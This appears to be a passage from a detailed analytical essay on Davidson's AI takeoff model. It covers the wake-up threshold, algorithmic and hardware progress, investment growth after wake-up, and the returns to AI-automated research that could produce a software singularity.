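The history of game-playing programs also suggests a larger gap. In chess, Go and checkers, programs took decades to go from the level of weak human players to that of the best, according to the research group AI Impacts. Davidson acknowledges that this is in tension with his forecast of a takeoff lasting a few years. One explanation is that the gap is at the high end of his range. Another is that those programs improved slowly because investment grew slowly and AI did none of the research.

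### Where recent models are on the scale

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a training run was about 5e26 FLOP of physical compute, for xAI's Grok 4. The wake-up threshold is about 5e30 effective FLOP, and our estimate of how close Grok 4 comes to it depends almost entirely on how fast we think algorithms have improved since 2020.

| Improvement in algorithms | Grok 4, effective FLOP | Distance to wake-up | Projected largest run in 2026, effective FLOP |
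|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 2e27 | 3.4 OOMs | 1.2e28 |
| 3 times a year | 1.2e29 | 1.6 OOMs | 1.6e30 |
| 6 times a year | 4e30 | 0.1 OOMs | 1e32 |

The first row uses the rate Davidson assumed. The last column is a projection, not an estimate of any actual model. It assumes that the largest run grew by another factor of 4.5 in a year, in line with the trend in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and adds a sixth year of algorithmic progress.

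By the model's table, the 2026 figure in the first row means that AI can automate no tasks, the figure in the middle row about 2% of tasks, and the figure in the bottom row 20%. The physical computation is the same in all three. Uncertainty about algorithms spans nearly 4 orders of magnitude by 2026, as much as Davidson's whole gap, so we can't tell from the size of a training run whether AI has passed the wake-up threshold.

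A better measurement of algorithmic progress would help, but it might not apply to AGI. Researchers usually measure how much less compute newer algorithms need for a task that AI can already do. The saving can depend on the scale. At the scale of the older hardware, the 2021 chess program Stockfish needed about 100 times less compute than the 1998 program Fritz to play equally well. At a scale 100 times larger, it needed about 500 times less. Measured in Elo points, however, Stockfish's lead was slightly smaller at the larger scale, about 800 points instead of 1,000. The *Takeoff speeds report* concludes that it's ambiguous whether progress depends on larger hardware.

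Schneider-Joseph argues that it is wrong to multiply compute by a fixed software factor. He cites Droppo and Elibol's measurements of two neural network designs, the older LSTM and the transformer, which modern language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with compute. If their curves are extended, the advantage is a factor of about 10 at 1e24 FLOP and about 1,400 at 1e36. An efficiency gain measured on today's models would then understate the gain at AGI scale by a factor of about 150. Three such advances would bring the error to a factor of several million. Extending a curve over so many OOMs is risky, but even a much weaker effect would move the models in the table closer to AGI.

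New abilities cause a deeper problem. In Davidson's framework, the compute needed for every task falls gradually as algorithms improve, including tasks that no AI can do yet. In practice, the first algorithm to achieve something often needs several OOMs less compute than any earlier algorithm would have. In the chess comparison, Fritz would have needed more than 10 OOMs of extra compute to match Stockfish at its best. Davidson concedes that a better account of such advances might imply that 1e36 FLOP would not have produced AGI with 2020 algorithms. The scale would then have no fixed endpoint, and the estimate of 5.3 OOMs to go would mean much less.

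Better algorithms also don't necessarily let an AI do harder tasks. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* notes that developers can use better algorithms to run more copies of an AI, run them faster or make them more intelligent. A company that cuts the cost of running its AI by 90% has made a large improvement, but the AI may still fail at the same tasks as before.

### Uneven abilities

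The model assumes that the effective compute of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. In Moravec's landscape, this means the water is at the same level everywhere. Tasks can differ greatly in difficulty, as long as those differences stay roughly the same while the water rises.

Davidson lists many such differences. AI has an advantage where there are plenty of examples to learn from, where it helps to memorise a lot, or where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. It also doesn't get bored. But some tasks need extreme reliability, and AI can be good enough to draft emails long before it is safe to let it drive.

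Developers can also change the order in which tasks become possible. Since 2024, they have relied heavily on reinforcement learning to train language models to reason at length before answering. This works best on problems where a computer can check the result, such as mathematics and programming. A model can improve greatly at these without getting much better at negotiating a contract or managing a team. Two training runs with the same total compute can therefore produce models with quite different strengths, but both models would have the same score in the table.

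Schneider-Joseph saw early on that this might favour AI research. Programs can often test code automatically, benchmarks make progress measurable, the work needs few robots, and AI companies are better placed than anyone to reorganise their work around AI. He was less sure about the parts of research that need deep understanding and creativity.

Training done after the main run also makes a model's total compute a worse guide to its abilities. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) defines the "compute-equivalent gain" of a technique as the increase in training compute that would have improved performance by the same amount. If a technique improves performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, its gain is 5, or about 0.7 OOMs. This is useful for comparing techniques on a particular benchmark, but a technique with a gain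 of 5 in mathematics may have no gain in another field, so we can't simply add 0.7 OOMs to the model's position on Davidson's scale.

The same difficulty affects policies that regulate AI by training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, discusses its proposed limits in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. These would prohibit post-training runs above 1e23 FLOP, about one five-thousandth of Grok 4's total training compute. MIRI is concerned that developers could make a dangerous model much more capable without increasing its original training, for example by using more compute for each answer.

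The gap can still serve as a rough average, because more training compute tends to improve AI at many tasks together. It is least reliable at the AGI end, because AGI requires AI to do essentially everything. If one valuable kind of work needs 3 more OOMs, AGI is 3 OOMs further away, even if AI already does everything else.

### Trading training for thinking time

AI can often do better at a task by using more computation on each answer, for example by writing out its reasoning or by producing many solutions and picking the best. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and selecting one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. If training data grew in proportion to the model, the larger model would take about 900 times as much compute to train, or nearly 3 OOMs more.

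This matters for AGI because the chips used to train it could run far more copies than needed. Davidson puts the number at 10 trillion. A training run of 1e36 FLOP that lasts four months, or about 1e7 seconds, performs 1e29 FLOP per second, and he guesses that one copy needs only 1e16 FLOP per second. It may therefore make sense to stop training earlier and let fewer copies think for longer.

For example, suppose a company stops training at 1e34 FLOP, a hundredth of the AGI requirement. It then runs this weaker AI on enough chips for 100 billion copies of a true AGI. Even if the weaker AI uses them so inefficiently that it does only as much as 1 billion AGIs, that could still be enough to automate all cognitive work. Davidson thinks using extra chips this way could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, and possibly more. When he includes this in the model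 with his best-guess numbers, full automation comes about five years earlier.

The exchange rate between training and inference compute varies. According to Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming competitions, can achieve the same performance with 1 OOM less training compute if it uses 1.5 OOMs more compute to generate solutions. In the other direction, developers can match Chinchilla with 1 OOM less compute per use by training a smaller model for longer, which takes 2 OOMs more training compute.

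It's unclear how far the trade can go. Davidson found that experiments support it for at least a few OOMs, while a theoretical argument seemed to show that it could continue almost indefinitely. In Schneider-Joseph's simple theoretical model, it stops at about 3 OOMs. He also criticised leaving the trade off by default in the Full Takeoff Model, because the results are so sensitive to it and companies have strong reasons to make it.

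Cost sets another limit. A company pays for training once but pays for thinking time whenever someone uses the model. Suppose performance depends on training compute multiplied by running compute, so that ten times more of one makes up for ten times less of the other. The cheapest way to reach a given level is then to spend equal amounts on both. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* likewise argues that the evidence on this tradeoff implies roughly equal spending. A company that cuts training by 3 OOMs and makes every answer 1,000 times more expensive may produce an impressive demonstration but may not be able to sell the result.

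The effect on the distance between wake-up and AGI depends on which tasks benefit. If more thinking lowered the training requirement only for the hardest tasks, a saving of 1 to 3 OOMs would cut the distance from 5.3 OOMs to between 2.3 and 4.3. Davidson's numbers give some reason to expect a larger saving near AGI, where the surplus of chips is greatest. By the same arithmetic, the chips from a training run at the wake-up threshold could run only about 50 million AGI-sized copies. That understates what would be available, since models at that stage would probably be smaller and the world would have other chips, but it is far below 10 trillion.

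If more thinking helped equally with all tasks, the gap between wake-up and AGI would stay at 5.3 OOMs and both would move closer. The wake-up threshold would fall from about 5e30 effective FLOP to between 5e27 and 5e29. Assuming algorithms improve threefold each year, Grok 4 is at 1.2e29 effective FLOP, which would be inside that range.

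## How fast spending rises after wake-up

In the Full Takeoff Model, wake-up changes how fast four quantities grow: the world's chip purchases, the share of chips used in the largest training run, hardware research, and software research. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson describes his estimates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", and his ranges are correspondingly wide.

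| What grows | Rate before wake-up | Rate after | Doubling time after | Range he finds plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI chips | about 20% | 22% | 3.2 years | 10–40% |
| Share of chips in the largest run | about 55% until 2030, then 0% | 75% | 11 months | 55–450% |
| Hardware research | 4–5% | 17% | 4.1 years | 8–35% |
| Software research | about 20% | 25% | 2.8 years | 15–40% |

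The first two rows add up to a continuously compounded growth rate of 97% a year, so spending on the largest training run grows by a factor of about 2.6 each year. This lasts until the run can't take a larger share of the world's chips. After that, spending on the run grows only at the 22% rate.

The "before" figures in those two rows follow from Davidson's projections to 2030. He expects the budget for the largest run to rise about 400-fold, from roughly $10 million for PaLM to $4 billion, while spending on AI chips rises about fivefold. Over eight years, that is 75% and 20% a year. If wake-up comes before 2030, annual growth in spending on the largest run rises only from 75% to 97%. The change is much bigger if wake-up comes later, because he assumes that the largest run's share of chips stays flat from 2030 until wake-up.

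Chip purchases barely speed up at all on these numbers, while hardware research grows about four times as fast as before.

### How fast factories can make more chips

Davidson expects supply to be the limit after wake-up, so he asks how fast the chip industry can expand and uses "spending on chips" to mean roughly the number of chips. If demand doubles the price of a chip, actual spending rises but the number of chips doesn't.

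The *Takeoff speeds report* looks for comparable cases of an industry expanding quickly:

| Comparison | Growth rate | What Davidson takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor revenue | 6% in 2012–20, 18% in 2018–20 | 5–20% |
| Revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer | 14% in 2011–21, 29% in 2019–21 | 15–30% |
| Munitions production in the Second World War | mostly 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Time to build a chip factory (2 to 5 years) | 14–35% | 10–25% |

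He considers the first comparison the least informative, because weak demand can hold back a whole industry's revenue. The 22% is the average of the midpoints of the other three ranges.

Each of those three has an obvious problem. TSMC can hire experts from its rivals, which the industry as a whole can't do. Its workforce also grew by only 8% a year, and Davidson doubts that output could grow by 30% for long without more staff. Munitions makers could refit existing factories, but a car plant can't be refitted to make advanced chips. The factory figure assumes, aggressively in Davidson's view, that the number of factories doubles in the time it takes to build one, as if the staff of each plant could set up another while training people to run it.

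He lowered the munitions and factory figures to allow for these problems. Without those adjustments, the three midpoints average 26% instead of 22%, so his judgement calls don't matter much. Whether these are the right comparisons matters more.

The market for AI chips was already growing by about 30% a year, which suggests growth faster than 22%, at least early on. Davidson gives this little weight because AI chips were probably displacing other chips, which can't continue once they make up most of the industry's output. But by his figures, AI chips brought in about $20 billion a year and all semiconductors $550 billion, so AI chip revenue could have grown more than 25-fold without any growth in the industry. Factories can't easily switch to AI chips, and some never could, but 22% still looks low for the first few years.

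New chips add to an existing stock, so if production suddenly grows faster, the number of chips in use takes time to catch up. The Full Takeoff Model includes this delay, which makes takeoff slightly slower.

### Room to scale

A company can train a much larger model without anyone making more chips, by using more of those that exist. The world's total computing capacity limits how far this can go. Drew Lohn of CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, spent about ten hours estimating that capacity for Davidson. Running every separate graphics processor in the world for a year would provide about 2e28 FLOP. Adding the graphics processors built into devices such as laptops raises this to 4e28, and adding weaker processors such as those in phones raises it to 2e29. Davidson thinks any of these estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

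The *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that a single run could realistically use at most 10% of a year's worth of the world's computation, such as 30% of all chips for four months. That put the limit at 2e27 to 2e28 FLOP when Davidson wrote, 3 to 4 orders of magnitude above the largest run he knew of.

Davidson expected this room to shrink by about 2 OOMs by 2030, because training budgets were growing much faster than the number of chips. That would leave 1 to 2 OOMs, and the model's median is 1. The room left at wake-up therefore depends on when wake-up happens. Davidson projects that a $1 billion run in 2030 would reach about 2e29 effective FLOP, so even his $4 billion run would reach only 8e29, short of the wake-up threshold of about 5e30. With his best-guess numbers, wake-up comes a few years after 2030, when the remaining room covers only 1 to 2 of the 5.3 OOMs still needed to reach AGI.

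If AGI is easier to train, the same mechanism is much more dangerous. Suppose wake-up comes early, with 2 OOMs of room left, and AGI is only 2 OOMs away. Davidson imagines one actor buying most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year and training a model with 100 times as much compute as any before it. Most of the progress from modest automation to AGI could then happen in a single training run.

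He points out that the surest way to prevent such a jump is to make training runs large before AI becomes very capable, so that they have no room left to grow by then. He doesn't recommend this, because it could also cause wake-up and bring AGI forward by many years.

### How fast one run can take a larger share

Training compute grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, a continuously compounded rate of 210% a year. Davidson subtracts 30 percentage points for cheaper computation and another 30 for higher spending on chips, and attributes the remaining 150 to growth in the share of chips used for the largest training run. At that rate, the share rises tenfold every 18 months.

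Davidson expects spending to grow more slowly after wake-up because it is hard to make so many chips work together efficiently on one model. Switching factories from other chips to ones suitable for AI may also take time. But his figures for the slower rate differ. In the detailed section of the *Takeoff speeds report*, his "wild guess" is an order of magnitude every two years, or a growth rate of 110%, while the summary of the same section gives 75%. His overview of the research gives "~3X per year (growth rate of 72%)", which is inconsistent if the rate is continuously compounded, because 72% roughly doubles spending each year and tripling it takes 110%.

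Davidson's other arithmetic fits the lower rate. He calculates that, without any help from AI, effective compute in the largest run grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first and 0.4 once the share stops rising. The difference of 0.3 OOMs a year corresponds to a rate of about 70%, whereas a rate of 110% would make the difference nearly 0.5. He also allows three years for the share to rise by an OOM, which implies a rate of about 75%. These figures come from a simplified calculation, so they don't establish which rate the full simulation uses.

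The choice of rate makes only a limited difference. With 1 OOM of room, the share reaches its ceiling in three years at 75% and in two at 110%. Both rates add the same amount of extra compute, but the faster one adds it a year earlier. The rate matters most when the distance to AGI is so short that companies could cover most of it by using more of the existing chips.

### Research budgets

For hardware research, Davidson again looks at cases where money suddenly became plentiful. After the Second World War, American spending on defence research grew by 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and federal spending on civilian research by 17% a year from 1950 to 1966. Spending on space research grew by 36% a year, but from a small base. Among companies with fast-growing sales, research spending rose by 17% a year at ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, and by 19% at Nvidia, both from 2016 to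 2021. TSMC's grew by only 4–5%, although it was spending heavily on factories.

Other research fields have typically grown by 2–10% a year. Davidson picks a rate well above this because the potential savings are so large. If someone plans to spend $1 trillion on computation for a training run, research that doubles the computation each dollar buys is worth about $500 billion. All semiconductor research cost only about $70 billion a year when he wrote. He also thinks there are enough talented people in finance, physics and materials science for the field to double every three or four years. The early response to covid-19 made him more optimistic, because the number of papers on the disease grew almost a hundredfold in six months. But he doubts the newcomers contributed as much as the existing experts.

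In the model, spending grows faster after wake-up but starts from the old budget. This may be too cautious. Davidson finds it plausible that spending on hardware research would quickly more than double before settling into slower growth. At 17% a year, the same increase takes over four years. But he isn't sure that laboratories could use that much money well so soon.

The figures for software are weaker. They come from a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, who estimated research effort from the number of authors on machine-learning papers. After Davidson's correction for inflation, research effort grew by 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in research on graphs. Davidson suspects these rates are too high, partly because someone who co-writes one paper may not be a full-time researcher. He uses the lowest as the rate before wake-up and adds a little to get 25% for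 the rate afterward.

If either of the other two figures is closer to the truth, software research would grow more slowly after wake-up than before, which makes no sense. The simplest fix would be to raise the later rate. But Davidson also used the 20% to estimate how much progress a given amount of research produces, so a higher figure would probably lower that estimate and cancel some of the effect.

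### Where the growth stops

Spending on chips can't grow by 22% a year forever, so the *Takeoff speeds report* caps it at 10% of world output, or roughly $10 trillion a year. Davidson starts from the 60% of output that he says goes to wages, since people might pay a similar amount to rent chips if AI did the work of human brains. He lowers this to 10% because running AI has other costs, and because AI labour may end up cheaper than human labour is now.

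Davidson's report also mentions a ceiling of 30%, apparently left over from an earlier draft, which makes his limits look more inconsistent than they are. If the world spends 10% of its output on chips and the largest training run can use 10% of them, that run costs at most 1% of world output, the same figure Davidson gives in his overview. That is far more than Bio Anchors allowed, because its training budget almost stops growing at about $200 billion.

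The limits on hardware research spending do conflict. The report sets the limit at 3% of world output, about $2.5 trillion a year, and the overview sets it at 1%. The leftover 30% may explain this difference too. Davidson estimated the higher limit by assuming $30 trillion of chip sales, dividing by six to get $5 trillion of research, and halving the result. With $10 trillion of sales, the same steps give about $0.8 trillion, or 1% of world output.

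Neither limit matters soon, because research spending that starts at $70 billion and grows by 17% a year takes about 15 years to reach the lower one and 20 to reach the higher one. It could reach them sooner if the starting figure should include all research in computing and electronics, which is about $400 billion. Counting only research aimed at AI chips would lower the starting figure to a few billion dollars and leave much more room for growth. Davidson thinks the narrow count is more relevant in the short term, when engineers can still adapt existing technology to AI, and the broad count later, when progress requires entirely new kinds of computer.

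### Who pays for it

None of these rates depends on whether AI makes money for its investors, which Davidson concedes is a weakness. Competition might push the price of AI down to little more than the cost of running it. Customers would then get nearly all the benefit, and investors would have no reason to pay for a larger model, however valuable AI was.

Davidson's best guesses imply that, without help from AI, covering the 5.3 OOMs from wake-up to AGI takes about 11 years. If spending on the largest run stopped growing at wake-up, while hardware and software kept improving as in his simplified calculation, it would take about 17 years. The delay would be longer if research budgets stalled too, which seems likely because many of the same firms pay for both.

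The objection is weaker for governments. An army doesn't need to sell what its AI produces, and a state can collect more tax from a more productive economy. Large technology companies can also subsidise AI from their other businesses for a while. But spending at the model's upper limits would be too large to sustain this way. If the world spends $10 trillion a year on chips, customers have to be willing to pay at least that much for what the chips do, or someone has to fund them at a loss.

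Later models derive investment from its expected returns. The closest thing to a profit test in the Full Takeoff Model is its definition of the wake-up threshold, which requires that firms that use AI would gain from it, but not that the companies that train AI would.

### Has wake-up already happened?

Large technology firms spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 and, after their first-quarter results, planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. That is a 77% rise, or a continuously compounded rate of 57%, compared with the 22% Davidson expected for chips after wake-up.

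The two rates measure different things. Capital spending includes buildings, power equipment and computers that have nothing to do with AI, and it rises with chip prices. But even if only half of the planned $725 billion pays for AI chips, that is about 18 times the $20 billion market Davidson described, which would be growth of about 72% a year over four years. Some of that growth could come from higher prices or from AI chips taking factory capacity from other products, the source of growth he gave little weight.

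Growth in training compute is a poor guide to whether wake-up has happened, because small budgets can grow very quickly without anyone expecting AI to transform the economy. Compute for the largest training runs has been growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, or about 140–160% continuously compounded. That is faster than in Davidson's numbers, where growth after wake-up starts at roughly 120%, with 97 points from higher spending and about 25 from cheaper computation. By this standard, wake-up would already have happened by 2012, when training compute was growing even faster but hardly anyone was investing seriously in AI.

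Training runs have also used up room to scale sooner than he expected. Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP in 2025, was only 0.6 to 1.6 OOMs below the limit he calculated from the chips of 2022. That limit has since risen because there are more chips. If their number had grown by 20% a year, about 0.9 to 1.9 OOMs would have been left, roughly what he predicted for 2030. Chip production has probably grown faster than that, so the room left was likely larger.

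Spending seems to have sped up. It is less clear whether this happened before AI could automate 6% of cognitive tasks, because estimates of effective compute are too uncertain. AI revenue is still far below the $3 trillion a year that those tasks are worth, which suggests that spending sped up first. But the threshold is based on what AI could do within a year, so revenue could also be low because firms have been slow to use AI.

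Business adoption has the opposite problem, because a firm counts as an adopter whether it uses AI for one task or for hundreds. If half of all firms used AI for 2% of their work, adoption would be 50%, but AI would be doing only 1% of the work. So adoption can be high while AI is still well short of 6%, or low after AI has passed it.

The comparison with $3 trillion is more useful for judging what investors must believe. If firms keep spending $725 billion a year, they will eventually need at least that much annual income from the equipment just to pay for replacing it. Some of this income will come from services that don't use AI, but if it all had to come from AI, it would be about a quarter of the $3 trillion people earn for 6% of cognitive work. Present sales alone can't justify this spending. Investors must expect AI to become much more useful, or fear what happens if their competitors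 are right.

Another view is that chips, power and finance are the main limits on spending. Limits on chips and power fit Davidson's account well, since he expected supply shortages after wake-up. But his 22% doesn't allow for the possibility that power stations and grid connections could hold growth below the rate at which factories can make chips.

If firms could get chips but not financing, lenders and shareholders would still be weighing AI against other investments and would not yet believe it is worth tens of trillions of dollars. The price of computation could help distinguish this case from a chip shortage, in which extra money pushes prices up. When financing is scarce, chips sit unsold and rental prices fall.

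A forecaster's 2025 update of the Full Takeoff Model used the faster growth in compute and algorithms of recent years and assumed that AI could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In it, most of society wakes up in 2026 and investment in chips, energy and AI companies surges. In Davidson's version, wake-up only speeds up spending, but the update also slowed the growth of compute from 2025 onwards. Continuing the earlier trend would require data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars each by around 2030.

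Large technology firms seem to have woken up, probably before AI reached the 6% mark. Their response may still be well short of the one Davidson had in mind, which also involved governments and armies. Even $725 billion is only about 0.7% of world output. If spending grew 22% a year, it would take 12 years to reach his ceiling of 10%. At the recent rate of 57%, it would take less than five.

Companies that scale up before AI can automate much reach each level of ability sooner, but they have fewer unused chips left to add as they approach AGI. By Davidson's argument about room to scale, this makes a sudden jump to AGI less likely.

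AI developers also paused some of their training in 2026 over safety concerns, which the model cannot represent. In the model, spending rises with AI ability, however alarming that ability is. Even when Davidson adjusts the model's results to get his personal forecast, he allows only for ordinary testing and gradual deployment, not for an unusually large effort to slow down, such as delaying deployment by more than six months.

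Short pauses would barely change his timetable. At 0.7 OOMs a year, a month without any progress loses about 0.06 OOMs, and six months lose 0.35. The lasting loss could be even smaller if researchers keep improving algorithms and factories keep delivering chips in the meantime. But the next training run can then be much larger than the last, so a pause in training alone restores some of the room for a sudden jump. A pause that also cut chip orders would avoid this, and it would slow AI down for longer because factories take years to build.

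## How much progress research spending buys

Research money speeds up AI only if researchers turn it into better chips and algorithms. To estimate how much they will achieve, Davidson uses the semi-endogenous growth model, in which each doubling of all the research ever done on a technology doubles its efficiency r times:

efficiency = constant × (cumulative research input)^r

The growth rates are then proportional:

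g(efficiency) = r × g(cumulative research input)

The research input can be inflation-adjusted dollars or years of work. Efficiency means FLOP per dollar for hardware and effective FLOP per physical FLOP for software.

Ideas get harder to find whatever the value of r, because each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last. If r is 1.25, it takes 74% more, and if r is 5, it takes 15% more.

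In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson admits he calls this model the best mainly because it broadly fits the evidence and has no obvious flaws.

### Chips

For hardware, Davidson divides the growth rate of FLOP per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative spending on semiconductor research:

| Period | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative research | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
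| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, graphics processors only | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

He uses the last figure, 5.2, and rounds it to 5 in his overview. The first three rows rely on just three readings of FLOP per dollar, for 1970, 2008 and 2018, so the exact values don't mean much.

The returns clearly got worse, though. After 2008, growth in cumulative research slowed by about a third, but chip improvement slowed by more than 60%. A constant r can't explain the whole slowdown. The Full Takeoff Model therefore lowers r as chips improve, until r reaches zero at the physical limits. Davidson notes that this could be too pessimistic if an entirely new kind of computer is easier to improve.

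The estimate also depends on what counts as chip research. If only research on AI chips counted, the measured growth in past spending would probably be faster, and the same progress would imply a lower r.

After wake-up, annual spending on hardware research grows by 17% a year. The law applies to cumulative research, which grows more slowly at first because most of it was done in earlier decades. Davidson calculates that cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach a growth rate above 10% a year. If it grew by 17% a year, FLOP per dollar would grow five times as fast, at 85% a year, and double about every ten months.

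A simplified version shows the delay. Suppose that annual and cumulative spending both grow by 5% a year until wake-up, when annual spending switches to 17%:

| Years after wake-up | Growth of cumulative research | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 25% | 2.8 years |
| 5 | 8.4% | 42% | 1.7 years |
| 10 | 11.8% | 59% | 1.2 years |
| 20 | 15.7% | 79% | 0.9 years |

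Over the first ten years, chips become about 67 times better per dollar, compared with 12 times without wake-up. The much faster growth in spending therefore adds a factor of about 5.5, or 0.7 of the 5.3 OOMs that separate wake-up from AGI in Davidson's best guess.

The model leaves out a sudden jump in the budget, which would help much sooner. In this example, doubling annual spending on the day of wake-up immediately raises the growth rate of cumulative research from 5% to 10%. Without the jump, that increase takes more than seven years.

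### Algorithms

The software estimate starts from the AlexNet study that Cotra used, in which the compute requirement halved every 16 months. This means efficiency grew at a rate of 52% a year. Davidson divides that by his 20% figure for the growth of computer-vision research and gets roughly 2.5. He then halves this to 1.25.

His main reason, which is also Cotra's, is that researchers get much quicker feedback on an image classifier than they could on AGI. He also suspects that people tend to measure progress in the areas where it is fastest. But he notes that some new algorithms save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, which would make progress towards AGI faster than the image results suggest.

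With r at 1.25 and research spending growing by 25% a year, software efficiency grows by 31% a year and doubles about every 2.2 years. Without the halving, it would double about every 1.1 years, and Davidson says AGI would come about three years sooner. In his simulations, he varies r from 0.8 to 5. At 25% spending growth, the doubling time ranges from 3.5 years to less than seven months.

The spending figure is at least as uncertain as the halving. Using Davidson's figure for language processing (36%) instead gives an r of 1.4 before the halving and 0.7 after it. Using the figure for graphs (42%) gives 1.2 before and 0.6 after.

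The estimate of r could also be too low. All three figures are for annual research, but the law uses cumulative research. If the field grew more slowly before 2012, its cumulative research grew more slowly than its annual research, and r should be higher.

By Davidson's numbers, the faster growth in research spending that wake-up brings adds only about 6 percentage points a year to software progress, so any dramatic acceleration has to come from AI doing the research.

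### The cost of working in parallel

Twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work and some steps can't start until earlier ones are finished. Growth economists call this "stepping on toes", and Davidson calls it the parallelisation penalty. He represents it by raising each year's research input to a power λ (lambda) that is less than 1. Doubling the number of researchers makes research about 1.6 times as productive if λ is 0.7, and about 1.4 times as productive if λ is 0.5.

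The penalty has little effect on forecasts of steady growth. Past data show only the product r × λ, because they already include the slowdown from researchers getting in each other's way. If the ratio of progress to spending is 2.5 and λ is 0.5, then r must be 5, and the product is still 2.5.

The penalty matters much more when research effort jumps. If AI suddenly provides 100 times as much research labour, progress is initially 100 times as fast with no penalty, but only 10 times as fast with λ at 0.5. Davidson ranks the penalty third among the inputs that most affect takeoff speed, just ahead of the returns to software research.

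### When AI does the research

Unlike human researchers, AI researchers can become more numerous when algorithms improve. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to run an AI, the same chips can run twice as many copies. The extra copies can then work on further improvements, so software progress can lead to more software progress even if nobody makes another chip.

Davidson imagines 1,000 AGIs that take a year to double the total amount of software research. This raises efficiency by a factor of 2^r, so the chips can run 2^r times as many AGIs. The next doubling takes twice as much work. If r is greater than 1, more than twice as many AGIs share that work, and they finish in less than a year. If r is less than 1, they take longer.

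| Doubling of cumulative research | AGIs, r = 0.7 | Time, r = 0.7 | AGIs, r = 1.25 | Time, r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 12 months | 1,000 | 12 months |
| Second | 1,600 | 15 months | 2,400 | 10 months |
| Third | 2,600 | 18 months | 5,700 | 8.5 months |
| Fourth | 4,300 | 22 months | 13,500 | 7 months |
| Fifth | 7,000 | 28 months | 32,000 | 6 months |

The table updates the number of AGIs only at the end of each step. If the number grew continuously, every step would be shorter, but the ratio between one step and the next would be the same.

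With the parallelisation penalty, acceleration requires r × λ > 1. Past data give that product directly, so the penalty doesn't make acceleration less likely.

Davidson calls the accelerating case a "software singularity" and the other a "software fizzle". With r at 1.25, the times in the last column shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over six years. That can't happen. Returns would fall below the threshold at some point, and progress would then slow unless the supply of chips kept growing.

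The name "fizzle" is misleading, because software can improve very quickly even when r is below 1. The speed depends on how long the first doubling takes, which Davidson roughly estimates. He guesses that 20,000 good researchers double software efficiency in two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years of work. He assumes that a doubling takes 100 times as much work by the time AGI arrives, or 4 million researcher-years. If training AGI took only 1e32 FLOP, a tenth of the chips from the training run could run 100 million AGIs. Davidson puts the first doubling at about a month, though his numbers work out closer to two weeks.

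Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, then take about six months if r is 1.25 and about four and a half years if r is 0.7. Even the slower case is faster than today. If algorithms now become three times as efficient each year, a thousandfold improvement takes more than six years, even with human researchers getting a growing supply of chips.

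### Newer estimates

Although Davidson greatly underestimated how fast algorithms improve, his value for r may be about right.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of algorithmic progress. Two are from Epoch AI, by Ho and colleagues (2024) and Ho (2026). Gundlach and colleagues (2025) find different rates for small and large models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) and Ho (2026) estimate progress across the whole process of building a model, while the others cover only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage.

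To get r, we also need the growth of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grows by a factor of two to three each year and the supply of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3. They assume that research input as a whole triples each year, a growth rate of 110%. The last column below divides each estimate of progress by that rate:

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Growth rate | Implied r |
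|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 times | 41% | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | 2.5 times | 92% | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 times | 110% | 1.0 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5 times | 125% | 1.1 |
| Ho (2026) | 10 times | 230% | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the middle row. They also report that the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year, which implies an r of roughly 0.85.

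Davidson's estimates of progress and of research growth were each about a fifth to a quarter of the rates in the middle row, so the errors largely cancel when he divides one by the other. The comparison isn't exact, because Cunningham and colleagues count the chips used for experiments as a research input, while Davidson counts paper authors.

None of these estimates shows convincingly whether the true value of r is above or below 1. If research inputs doubled each year instead of tripling, every r in the table would be almost 60% higher. The method also assumes that algorithms improve at a steady rate. That may no longer be true, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

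The r > 1 threshold applies when AI does all the research. When AI only helps, Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by two other numbers. One is how much AI's capabilities improve when algorithms get better, and the other is how much research effort increases when AI gets more capable. If the product is greater than 1, AI progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or chips.

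The Epoch Capabilities Index measures a model's capability by combining its scores on many benchmarks. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 7 points. If r is 1, each extra point would have to make AI research 15% more productive for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

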